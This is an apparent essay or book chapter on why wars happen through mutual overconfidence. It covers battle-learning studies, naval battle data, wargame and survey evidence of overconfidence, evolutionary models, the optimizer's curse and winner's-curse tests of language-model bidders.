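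In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) thought researchers should look at individual battles rather than whole wars or years of war, as earlier tests had. He set out two accounts of what the sides learn from battles. If they learn about their chances in a long war, each informative battle should make peace more likely. If they learn about each other's resolve, peace should become more likely at first, as bluffing states drop out, and then less likely, because only the states that really wanted to fight are left.

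This is a clever way to separate two theories that are otherwise hard to tell apart, but it needs very good data. Ramsay used a US Army data set that covers mainly wars involving Western powers or Israel and contains no naval battles. It records more than twenty battles for Okinawa and only one for the whole war between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939–40. Another researcher checked eight randomly chosen battles from 1600 to 1973 against historical accounts and found a poor match, so Ramsay used only the twentieth-century data, where the records are better. He reports that his results agree with many intuitive claims about how wars end.

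The amount of fighting is in any case a rough guide to how much the sides have learned. To see why, suppose that the two strong agents from the earlier example learn only from who wins the battles, that each battle has the same odds as the whole war, and that the war's remaining cost stays at 0.15 for each side.

| Battles so far | Agent 1's estimate of winning | Agent 2's estimate of winning | Sum | Deal possible |
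|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.400 | no |
| agent 1 wins one | 0.757 | 0.567 | 1.324 | no |
| each wins one | 0.606 | 0.606 | 1.212 | yes |
| agent 1 wins two | 0.806 | 0.515 | 1.321 | no |

After one victory each, both agents suspect that the other is strong, and they can settle. If agent 1 wins both battles instead, agent 2 learns almost the whole truth about agent 1's strength, but agent 1 becomes more convinced that agent 2 is weak. There is still no deal that both would accept. Both cases involve two battles, so a study that counted battles would treat them as the same.

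*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) describes significant disagreement among researchers over how, and how much, news from the battlefield promotes settlement. Even a clear finding that wars end as the sides learn would show only that disagreement between the sides helped to prolong the fighting, since two governments can start a war for some other reason and disagree about its likely outcome once it is under way.

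### How well capability ratios predict who wins

Bas and Schub's estimates of each side's chances, like many tests based on parity, depend on standard measures of national strength. The usual comparison is the capability ratio, which is one state's share of the two states' combined score on such a measure. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes.

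This is a serious problem for the tests, because a government with good intelligence would not base its estimate on a number that predicts so little. The chances that researchers calculate from the index may therefore be far from anything leaders believed, and two states at parity on the index may not have been evenly matched. Random errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller, which could be one reason Bas and Schub found only a small one. But errors can also create a false effect, for example if the index consistently overrates a type of state that gets into many disputes.

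Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. It uses the same data as the old ratio, so much of the ratio's weakness must come from how it combines the figures. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* reports that the new score improved predictions in numerous studies of pairs of states. The score also changed one substantive conclusion, with conflict now appearing most likely when the more powerful state was getting the smaller share of the benefits. Such a state can expect to gain from a war even if both sides agree on the odds.

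Capability ratios may also fail for a reason more favourable to the theory. If a visibly weaker state fights only when it has hidden strength to make up the difference, visible strength should not predict who wins the wars that both sides chose. The ratio would then fail because of mutual optimism, even if it measured visible strength perfectly. To distinguish this explanation from bad measurement, researchers need fights that one side did not choose.

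### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey found such fights in naval history. In the age of sail, an admiral who disliked the odds could usually leave without losing much, because the sea he gave up was worth nothing to the enemy and governments seldom punished admirals for avoiding a superior fleet. Lindsey's dissertation covers 92 battles that the British navy fought with at least four ships on each side. In 34 of them, both admirals chose to fight. In the other 58, at least one fleet was caught trying to escape, was trapped, had to protect a convoy, or was under orders to fight whatever the odds.

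The battle of Beachy Head in 1690 was fought under orders. The Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, and his council of war voted unanimously to withdraw. The Queen ordered him to fight, and he lost badly. The visible balance of forces should predict the result of a battle like this, but not of one that both admirals want to fight, because then the admiral with fewer guns must have some other reason for confidence, such as better crews.

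Lindsey compared each fleet's share of the guns in a battle, or its share of the ships when gun counts were missing, with the proportion of the enemy's ships that it captured or sank. In battles that one side had not chosen to fight, a fleet with 10 percentage points more of the guns captured or sank about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships. In battles that both sides had chosen to fight, the difference was about 1 point. Bad data on the guns can't easily explain the second result, since the same kind of data predicted losses well in the first group.

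The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The second group had only 34 battles, so Lindsey could have missed a moderate relationship between guns and results, and the difference between the two groups was clear only when he adjusted losses for fleet size. The published version, whose abstract appeared in the *Marginal Revolution* post *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), has the same main result.

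The admirals also seem to have judged their chances well. When only one side could avoid battle, that side captured or sank 45% of the enemy's ships on average, after subtracting its own losses. Admirals who badly overrated themselves would not have done so well. Lindsey's results therefore support the view that two competent commanders can both choose to fight because each knows something the other doesn't. It is harder to say how far this applies to governments, which can rarely leave a dispute without giving something up. Lindsey also argues that tests on wars between states cannot separate the effects of optimism from those of commitment problems.

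### Recording the estimates of AI agents

All of these tests infer beliefs indirectly, but investigators could ask AI agents for their beliefs directly. Before every offer and every decision to fight, each agent would record its chance of winning, the losses it expected from fighting and the smallest settlement it would accept. The opponent must not see the record, or a weak agent would have the usual reason to bluff. The agents would have to keep the record in every dispute, whether they fought or settled. Investigators could then compare how often agents fight when their recorded estimates leave no room for a deal with how often they fight when the estimates do leave room for one.

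A dispute that is settled peacefully has no winner, so it can't show whether the estimates were accurate. But if the contest takes place in software, investigators can return to the starting position and have the agents fight a hundred times. This would let them estimate the true odds even for disputes that ended peacefully, which historians can't do for a war over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Investigators could also check what each agent knew to tell whether an inflated estimate came from missing information or poor reasoning.

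Investigators could also give agents secret allies at random. This would remove the main weakness of Bas and Schub's study, which is that states may have sought secret allies because they already planned to fight. Investigators would need about 2,100 disputes with secret allies and 2,100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the rise from 2.7% to 4.3% at the 5% significance level. Historians could document far fewer crises in detail, but programs could play that many quickly.

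Lindsey doubts that we can learn much about war from laboratory games with people, because the stakes are small and slight changes in the rules of bargaining change the theory's predictions. The second problem applies equally to AI agents, since those in the earlier example fought far more often when either could start a war alone. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test under several sets of rules, including those the agents would face in real use.

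The recorded estimates might also have little effect on what agents do. If agents that record a 70% chance of winning accept the same offers as agents that record 50%, and both expect the same cost of war, the estimate isn't affecting the decision, and correcting it would not prevent a war. Outside experiments, the records would belong to rival companies or governments. A company whose agent had won a good settlement by bluffing would have little reason to publish the estimate that revealed the bluff.

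## Overconfidence in wargames and among security officials

Before a wargame, experimenters can ask human players what they expect, then compare their answers with the result. The political scientist Dominic Johnson did this with Rose McDermott and other colleagues in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006).

### Wargames with human players

The players used networked computers, and each led a country in a dispute with another player's country. Before the game, every player predicted their own rank among the participants. This tests for overplacement, or rating oneself too highly relative to others. A single high prediction may be right, but if a group's predictions average better than the middle rank, some must be too high.

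*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) recalls that the men in this game were overconfident and the women were not, and that more overconfident players were more likely to attack, including without provocation. Players who predicted the best ranks for themselves tended to do worse than the others. Men, who have more testosterone, also had higher expectations of their own performance than women had of theirs. But within each sex, testosterone did not predict players' expectations, so the experiment couldn't separate the hormone's effect from that of any other difference between the sexes.

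The players made their predictions first, so they can't have invented them to justify an attack. But the experimenters did not assign confidence at random. A competitive person may both expect to win and enjoy attacking, so correcting the expectation might not prevent the attack. Expecting a high rank among all players is also different from expecting to beat a particular opponent. Two players who each expect to finish in the top fifth can both be right, so their predictions don't amount to a joint overestimate.

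The experimenters worried that people in a competitive game might simply be trying to win, so for the 2012 study they used written crises with no opponent and no score. They asked 130 men at the University of California at Santa Barbara, mostly students, to respond as president of the United States to a hijacked airliner, a Taliban offensive in Afghanistan, and a Latin American government that had nationalized American companies. In each crisis, the participants could make concessions, negotiate or use force. They then rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely their choice was to succeed.

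The participants used force in 34% of their choices, negotiated in 56% and made concessions in 10%. Those who chose more aggressive options were more confident of success. The link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.19. When two participants differed in both confidence and aggression, the more confident one was also the more aggressive roughly 60% of the time. Confidence still predicted aggression after the researchers controlled for how conservative each participant was. The researchers could not measure overconfidence, because nobody knows whether an imaginary raid would have succeeded.

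A rational president might produce the same pattern. If negotiation reliably brings half the prize and fighting costs 15% of the prize's value, force is worth choosing only when the chance of winning is above 65%. Presidents who chose force would then report more confidence than those who negotiated, even if all of them judged their chances correctly. Johnson and colleagues reject this explanation partly because Republicans were more confident than Democrats who had chosen the same option in nearly every comparison. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and even if real, they would show only that party also affects confidence. People may still demand better odds before choosing a riskier option.

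The two experiments make it more plausible that confident people choose force more readily than others in the same situation, which is hard to show with historical cases. They do not show how governments behave, because the participants had no staff to challenge them, no voters to answer to and no lives at stake, and had not spent a career competing for high office.

### Two thousand security officials

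Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested people much closer to real decisions. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe. They came from more than forty countries, all NATO allies or partners, and nearly three quarters were serving officers. Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

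When the officials gave statements a 90% chance of being true, 57% of them were true, and when they gave statements a 10% chance, 32% were. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. This excessive certainty is called overprecision. The officials did no better than people recruited online to take one of the same surveys. They did worse than volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, though it used different questions.

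| Stated chance | True, security officials | True, people recruited online | True, tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Friedman also calculated each official's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with true statements counted as 1 and false ones as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.250, but the average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. 96% of them would have improved their scores by moving every answer closer to 50%.

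Surveys of this kind can exaggerate overconfidence if researchers choose questions for their surprising answers. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Friedman also collected about 2,500 forecasts of events that had not yet happened, and the officials were even more overconfident about these.

In the bargaining model, an error of this size could prevent a settlement even if only one side made it. Suppose officials on side 1 put its chance of winning at 0.90 when the true chance is 0.57, and side 2 correctly puts its own chance at 0.43. With war costs of 0.15 each, side 1 demands at least 0.75 of the prize and side 2 at least 0.28, which add up to 1.03, so no deal is possible. If side 1 knew the true odds, it would accept 0.42, and both sides would accept any deal that gave side 1 between 0.42 and 0.72. But overprecision can also make officials too pessimistic.

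A second bias in the data points more consistently towards optimism. Friedman gave some officials a question and others its mirror image, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for such a pair should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. He calls this a bias towards false positives, meaning that people too readily believe a statement put to them. It may arise because reasons why something is true come to mind more easily than reasons why it is false. He suggests that this bias may contribute to mutual optimism.

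If two governments each asked their officials only how likely their own side was to win, this bias might make the two answers add up to 110%, even if neither group of officials favored its own army. That excess of 0.10 would not prevent a deal if the combined cost of fighting were 0.30, but it would if the combined cost were 0.04, or 0.02 for each side. A government could guard against this by asking its officials for the chances of victory, defeat and stalemate together, and requiring the answers to add up to 100%.

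The officials' overconfidence was also fairly easy to reduce. At the start of some surveys, Friedman showed a random group of participants how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took about two minutes to read. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not seen the material, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. Even the trained officials would have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not measure how long the effect lasts, and he did not test whether the training makes anyone less willing to fight. Researchers could test this by giving the training to randomly chosen players before a wargame and counting their attacks.

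Friedman grants that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and that his results measure their intuitions. Formal analysis may correct some of the errors. He cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident. But leaders don't always wait for formal analysis. In Friedman's account, senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on their intuition that the US military could easily stabilize the country.

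### Optimism after the decision

*The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney 2011) tries to explain why governments are so often fearful in peacetime and overconfident on the eve of war. It borrows a model from experimental psychology in which people weigh their options fairly impartially until they make a decision, then switch to a mindset suited to carrying it out. In this second mindset, people look for evidence that supports the plan, overrate their control over events and become more optimistic. The theory takes its name from the river Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, after which he could not turn back.

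If the theory is right, some of the optimism that historians find before wars results from the decision to fight. This optimism can still make war more likely if a settlement remains possible after the decision. Suppose two sides each put their chance of winning at 0.60, and each would accept 0.45 of what is in dispute. One government then decides on war, and its estimate rises to 0.75 as it prepares. It now demands at least 0.60, which brings the two demands to 1.05, so no settlement can satisfy both sides.

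The theory could explain why some leaders showed confidence in August 1914 after fear had dominated the discussions in every capital in July. But it is hard to test on historical cases because governments seldom decide on war at a single moment, and a historian who dates the decision by the first signs of confidence has already assumed that the theory is true. Johnson (2004), in *Who dares wins*, compared crises that led to war with crises that did not. He found that inflated self-assessments shaped decisions before the First World War and the Vietnam War, but that leaders kept them in check in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Four well-known cases are not enough to establish the idea, though they do illustrate it.

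The participants in the 2012 crisis study also rated their chances after choosing, so choosing may have made them more confident. Johnson and colleagues reply that choosing should then have raised everyone's confidence, whether they chose force or concessions. The reply is fair unless people feel a greater need to justify more dangerous choices. The Belfer Center's *Crossing the Rubicon* advises policymakers to anticipate this shift in confidence, because it is subconscious and difficult to counter. Policymakers and AI agents could do this by recording their estimates of success before they decide.

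### Why the bias might persist

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) presents a model in which overconfidence can be an advantage. This could explain why evolution or experience hasn't corrected it, even if it leads people into fights they lose. In the model, two individuals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, they get it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms them both, and the stronger one wins the prize. If neither does, neither gets anything.

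Johnson and Fowler asked which bias about one's own strength survives when individuals who do better leave more copies of themselves. In their model, each individual compares its strength with its opponent's and claims a prize only if it thinks it would win. It may have a constant bias about its own strength. It also always misjudges its opponent by a fixed amount, say 10 points, and is equally likely to judge too high or too low.

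If an individual overrates both itself and its opponent by 10 points, the errors cancel and it claims the prize exactly when it is stronger. If it overrates itself by 10 and underrates its opponent by 10, it claims the prize against anyone less than 20 points stronger. An individual that overrates itself by 10 therefore never gives up a prize it could have won, but it sometimes starts a fight it is bound to lose. One that underrates itself by 10 never claims a prize against a stronger opponent, but half the time it gives way to opponents up to 20 points weaker.

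Suppose everyone else is overconfident, the prize is worth r, and a fight costs c. The overconfident individual makes two equally common kinds of claim that the timid one does not. Against slightly weaker opponents, it always wins the prize but has to fight half the time, so these claims are worth r − c/2 on average. Slightly stronger opponents always fight back, so each claim against them loses c. Overconfidence therefore does better if r − c/2 is greater than c, meaning the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. Johnson and Fowler prove that under this condition no other level of confidence can spread in an overconfident population.

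| Cost of a fight (prize = 1) | Average gain from extra claims against weaker opponents | Loss from extra claims against stronger opponents | Overconfidence beats timidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.925 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | no |

The advantage is greatest when fights are cheap. Those are also the contests in which the smallest joint overestimate can rule out a settlement.

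Overconfidence benefits each individual but can leave everyone worse off. When errors of judgment are small compared with differences in strength, an overconfident population fights about four times as often as an unbiased one. At a cost of 0.50, everyone would be better off if nobody were biased. But an individual that corrected its own bias while its rivals stayed overconfident, and still claimed only when it expected to win, would do worse than those rivals.

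In this model the bias equals the size of the error about opponents, so greater uncertainty favours more overconfidence. Johnson and Fowler found a similar pattern in simulations with errors of varying size. They conclude that people are likely to be most overconfident about unfamiliar opponents and new technologies, where mistakes may be most dangerous. The result doesn't depend on bluffing, because opponents in the model don't see or believe an individual's inflated view of itself.

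### A simulated world of overconfident states

In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) ran a computer simulation in which 50 states competed for territory on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state drew resources from its provinces and multiplied its own total by a confidence factor before deciding whether to attack. A state with a factor of 2 thought it had twice its actual resources. Half of all states started with a factor below 1, so they underestimated their own resources. States saw their neighbours' resources accurately and attacked the neighbour they had the best chance of beating, if they put that chance above 50%. Actual resources determined the odds of winning, and the winner took a province.

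The researchers expected overconfident states to die out, because their extra wars would always be against stronger opponents. In most runs one state eventually conquered the rest, and the winner was usually moderately overconfident. When they varied the map size, the number of states and other settings, the median confidence factor at the end averaged about 1.6 and never fell below 1.

They give three reasons. First, overconfident states fought more wars. Many were destroyed, but a few won several wars early by luck, and the territory they gained made later victories easier. Second, overconfident states often attacked the same weak neighbour at the same time, forcing it to divide its defences. Third, the effect of overconfidence depended on the odds states required before attacking. When states required more than a 50% chance of winning, unbiased states passed up wars they would probably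 have won, and overconfidence became an even greater advantage. When states were willing to attack at worse odds, underconfident states did better.

In the versions of the simulation behind these figures, the only thing lost in a war was the loser's province. When the researchers made fighting destroy resources on both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as the damage grew. They left out defensive alliances, which could have protected weak states. They suspect that overconfidence no longer benefits states, because modern wars do so much damage.

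### Boldness without false belief

Neither model allows the two sides to divide the prize, so neither shows that overconfidence is beneficial when a settlement is available. More fundamentally, the models may show the benefit of boldness rather than of mistaken beliefs. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that such explanations need to distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes. A biased belief can be part of the best available way of making decisions, whereas a biased outcome is by definition worse than what was possible.

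Suppose an individual in Johnson and Fowler's model sees an opponent that looks as strong as itself but is really either 10 points stronger or 10 points weaker. If strengths vary widely, the two are about equally likely, so a calibrated individual would give itself a 50% chance of winning a fight. If it calculated the average result of claiming the prize, it would still make the claim whenever the prize was worth more than one and a half times the cost of fighting. It would then behave as the overconfident individual does, without believing anything false. Overconfidence helps in the model because individuals claim only when they expect to win, which is too cautious when the prize is valuable, and the bias offsets that caution.

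Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that a suitable attitude to risk could produce the same behaviour as overconfidence. They argue that overconfidence is simpler, since an individual that overrates itself by a fixed amount doesn't have to calculate probabilities and costs. This may be a good reason to expect the bias in animals and people, but it is a weaker reason to expect it in a program that can do such a calculation in a fraction of a second.

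Two calibrated sides and two overconfident sides can behave the same way when their only options are to claim or give way, but they may behave very differently when someone proposes a compromise. If both sides are calibrated and each thinks the other is its equal, each values a fight at 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, so they can settle. If both are overconfident and treat victory as certain, each values a fight at 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85, so they can't settle.

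The evidence about people is also mixed. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that the existing data are a poor match for the idea that people evolved to be overconfident when success brings large gains and failure does little harm, and that some findings contradict it. In the 2006 wargame, the most confident players did worse than the others, so there is no evidence there that their optimism helped them. This doesn't refute the models, which concern average results over many contests and allow that people can be too confident.

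### Agents selected for winning

Johnson and Fowler suggest that their model applies to anything that replicates, and that overconfidence can spread much faster through imitation and trial and error than through genes. A developer who ran thousands of contests between AI agents, copied those that won most often and discarded the rest would be applying this kind of selection.

Scoring the agents' forecasts would have a different effect. An agent that always forecast 90% when its true chance was 57% would have an average Brier score of about 0.35, compared with 0.25 for an agent that forecast 57%, so the developer would keep the accurate one. Winnings from contests depend only on what an agent does. Selection for winning could therefore favour agents with inflated estimates, or agents with accurate estimates and a greater willingness to take risks. (Researchers have already found overconfidence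 in language models, but they did not breed those models by having them fight.)

A rule that a developer imposes to keep its agents cautious may instead make them overconfident. Suppose a company forbids its agents to bring a patent suit unless they estimate at least a 70% chance of winning, and it keeps and copies the agents that earn the most. A suit with a 55% chance is worth 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 on average if the other side refuses to settle. An accurate agent has to pass it up, but one that overrates its chances by 15 percentage points brings the suit. Over many such cases the overconfident agent earns more, so the company copies it.

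## Choosing the best-looking of many war plans

A planner with unbiased estimates can still become too optimistic if it compares several plans and adopts the one that looks best. If its estimates contain random error, a plan it overrates is more likely to look best than one it underrates, so the chosen plan will probably do worse than estimated.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, an analyst estimates the values of three options, each truly worth 0, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who takes it at face value expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) attributes slow checkout lanes and disappointing second dates to the same mechanism.

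The overestimate shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because true value then has more influence on which one is chosen. If the three options are 1 apart in true value, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54 on average. If they are 3 apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07. They come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had put the first overestimate at 0.22.

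### Two sides with twenty plans each

Suppose two sides each compare 20 plans for the same war. Every plan truly has a 50% chance of winning, but each side estimates these chances with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so on average each side's best plan appears to have a 0.50 + 1.87 × 0.10 = 0.687 chance of winning. The two estimates add up to about 1.37. If war costs each side 0.15 of the prize, each demands about 0.54 of it to settle, and no settlement can satisfy both.

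The two sides would fail to find a deal in about 84% of such disputes. They would still find one in the rest because the estimates vary between disputes. The outcome depends heavily on how many plans they compare.

| Plans compared by each side | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Sum for both sides | Deal possible at these estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | yes |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.23 | yes |
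| 10 | 0.65 | 1.31 | no |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.37 | no |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | no |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.65 | no |

Neither side has private information about its strength here, and neither is biased in its own favor when it estimates a plan's chances. A developer who checked all 20 of a planner's estimates against the truth would find that they averaged 0.50, which is correct. The error shows up only in the chosen plans, which the planner expected to win 69% of the time but which win half the time.

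The estimates are therefore unbiased but not calibrated. If a planner were calibrated for each plan and its errors were independent, it could choose the highest estimate without being disappointed on average. So the curse involves a subtle error of reasoning, in which the planner treats a noisy measurement of a plan's chances as the best available estimate of them.

### The strategist's curse

The political scientist Dan Altman applied this logic to war in *The Strategist's Curse* (2015). He argued that when governments choose among strategies, they tend to pick ones they overrate, so they can go to war with false optimism even if their assessments have no general bias. Selection can therefore produce the optimism in Blainey's thesis without moods or boasting.

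Choosing the best-looking plan can also make leaders overconfident when they think all their options are bad. The German planners of 1914 saw their plan as the best of several bad options, but that still meant choosing the one with the most favorable estimate. If a government has 20 plans that each truly have a 10% chance of success, and judges them with the same error as before, the best will appear to have a 29% chance. Its leaders may then feel that they are taking a desperate gamble, as Japan's did in 1941, and still overrate their chances almost threefold.

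The theory is hard to apply to real governments mainly because the errors in a staff's estimates are rarely independent. Twenty plans for invading the same country all rest on one judgment of its army. If the staff underrates that army, it overrates every plan by a similar amount, and comparing the plans adds little optimism. Suppose half the variance of the errors is common to all the plans. The best of 20 then appears to have a 63% chance of winning on average, instead of 69%, and the two sides' estimates add up to 126%, which is low enough to leave room for a deal.

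The theory is also hard to test. It predicts that a government will overrate its chosen plan more than the plans it rejected, but nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out. A historian could at least check whether governments that considered many plans were more optimistic than those with only one. Even if they were, the optimism might have come first, since a confident government might commission more plans because it already expects to fight.

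### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the planner would have expected of a plan before evaluating it. The noisier the estimate, the further the planner should move it towards the prior. If true chances vary between plans with standard deviation τ, and the planner's errors have standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is

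prior average + w × (raw estimate − prior average), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

In the 20-plan example, the plans don't differ, so τ and w are both 0. Every corrected estimate is 0.50, each side will settle for 0.35, and a range of deals 0.30 wide is available again. A side can make this correction by itself, without trusting its opponent or revealing anything, which it would have to do to resolve a disagreement caused by private information.

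Suppose instead that the plans' true chances of winning vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same as that of the errors. Then w is 1/2. The best-looking of 20 plans has an estimated chance of 0.76 on average, which the correction lowers to 0.63. Plans chosen this way would win at that corrected rate against an average opposing plan.

The opponent has also picked its best plan. If both sides improve equally by choosing well, the improvements cancel and the true odds are even. If each side corrects for noise but assumes an average opponent, their estimated chances of winning still add up to 1.26. A deal is then possible if each side loses 0.15 from fighting, but not if each loses 0.02. To remove the rest of the error, each side has to assume that its opponent has searched equally hard for a good plan.

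The correction also depends on the prior. A staff might base its prior on the plans its army has carried out, because their results are known. But the army chose those plans because they looked best, and in this example such plans win 63% of the time against average opposition. If the staff uses 63% as its prior for all plans, the corrected estimate for the best-looking plan is 0.70. If both staffs did this, there would again be no room for a deal. People may find this kind of mistake hard to avoid. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* describes a related bias. When people see values beyond some limit only as the limit itself, they rely too heavily on the distorted sample.

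*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. (Its title uses "winner's curse" for the effect of choosing among one's own estimates.) The paper proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, which makes a poor prior less harmful. That is sensible for a firm that runs many experiments, but a government planning its first war in decades would have little data to estimate these factors.

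A planner can also underestimate the size of its errors. If it believes their standard deviation is 0.05 when it is actually 0.10, it will set w at 0.8 instead of 0.5 and lower its estimate for the best plan only to 0.71. The security officials in Friedman's surveys were far too certain of their judgments, so they would probably shrink their estimates too little.

Subtracting the same amount from every plan's estimate doesn't work when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose a staff rates a familiar plan at 0.60 with an error of 0.05 and a daring new one at 0.65 with an error of 0.20. With the same prior as before, the corrected estimates are 0.58 for the familiar plan and 0.53 for the daring one, so the familiar plan is better. Subtracting 0.10 from both would still rank the daring plan first. Governments that skip the correction will tend to choose the plans they understand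 least.

Even a government with a single plan can make this error. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* considers a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision-maker then takes whichever option looks better. War plans have this form because planners prepare a reply to each possible enemy move. Suppose a staff considers ten equally likely enemy moves and compares two replies to each. Every reply has a true win probability of 0.50, which the staff estimates with an error of 0.10. The estimate for the better-looking reply to each move averages 0.56, so the estimate for the whole plan also averages 0.56. Studying more enemy moves makes the plan's estimate vary less, but its average stays at 0.56.

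### Houses that people chose

People do not seem to make the correction on their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova's *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers judged things such as house prices and job candidates' scores. In one experiment, described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, people read the listing sheets for recently sold homes, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They significantly overestimated it compared with people's estimates for single houses assigned at random.

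In another experiment, people estimated the prices before choosing a house, and they had already overestimated the ones they went on to choose. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people justifying a choice they have made, so it is distinct from the optimism that Johnson and Tierney expect after a decision for war. A government that recorded its estimates before deciding, to guard against that later optimism, would still record an inflated figure for the plan it was about to choose.

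Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova found more overoptimism when the options' true values were close together, when people were less certain of those values, and when there were more options, as Smith and Winkler's arithmetic predicts. Military planners differ from house buyers in many ways, but trained planners would have to be unusually good at statistics to avoid a mistake that managers make about house prices.

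### The winner's curse in auctions

In a common-value auction, such as one for an oil field, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a noisy estimate of that value. The company with the highest estimate will probably bid the most, and it tends to pay too much unless it allows for the fact that, if it wins, its rivals' estimates were probably lower. This is called the winner's curse.

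The winner's curse has similar arithmetic to the optimizer's curse, since the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within $20 of the true value, the highest of four estimates is on average $12 too high, and the highest of seven is $15 too high. But a bidder can suffer the winner's curse after making a single estimate, because the evidence that it is too high comes from the other bidders' behaviour. In war, the corresponding evidence is the opponent's willingness to fight, which Fey and Ramsay built into their theorem.

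The two errors need different remedies, and a developer could tell them apart by replaying contests. If an agent's chosen plan does worse than forecast against randomly selected opponents, the agent probably overrated it while searching. If the forecast is accurate against random opponents but too high against those that refused to settle, the agent did not treat their refusal as evidence of strength. The strong agents in the earlier example, which won 70% of all their contests but only half of those against other strong agents, made only the second error.

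Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested language models in such auctions. They had copies of a model bid against each other and told each copy to maximize its expected profit. In first-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays its own bid, winning copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o lost money on average, and they lost more when there were more bidders. They did better in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

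| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

Human bidders show the same pattern. In a 1986 experiment that Shah and colleagues use for comparison, winners lost an average of about $1.68 in auctions with four bidders and $3.68 in auctions with seven.

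They also compared five models in auctions with three bidders. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasons at length before answering, almost exactly matched the theoretical benchmark when it knew what the item was worth to it. In first-price common-value auctions, its bids missed the benchmark by 30% on average, compared with 54% to 60% for the other four models. Longer reasoning seems to have reduced the winner's curse without removing it. However, the GPT-5-mini result rests on only 30 bids, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

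The losses are also hard to interpret because most signals in Shah and colleagues' basic common-value design contain no information about the item. The item is always worth between 20 and 29, while a bidder's signal can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, so a signal anywhere from 9 to 40 is equally compatible with every value in the range. A bidder that knew these limits should have ignored most signals. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from trusting uninformative signals, the same mistake as failing to shrink an estimate towards the prior, and only some from neglecting what winning reveals. A design with more informative signals would separate the two better.

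### Planners that search more

An AI planner can compare thousands of plans where a human staff compares a few. This may make it more exposed to the optimizer's curse, but that depends first on how it uses its computing time.

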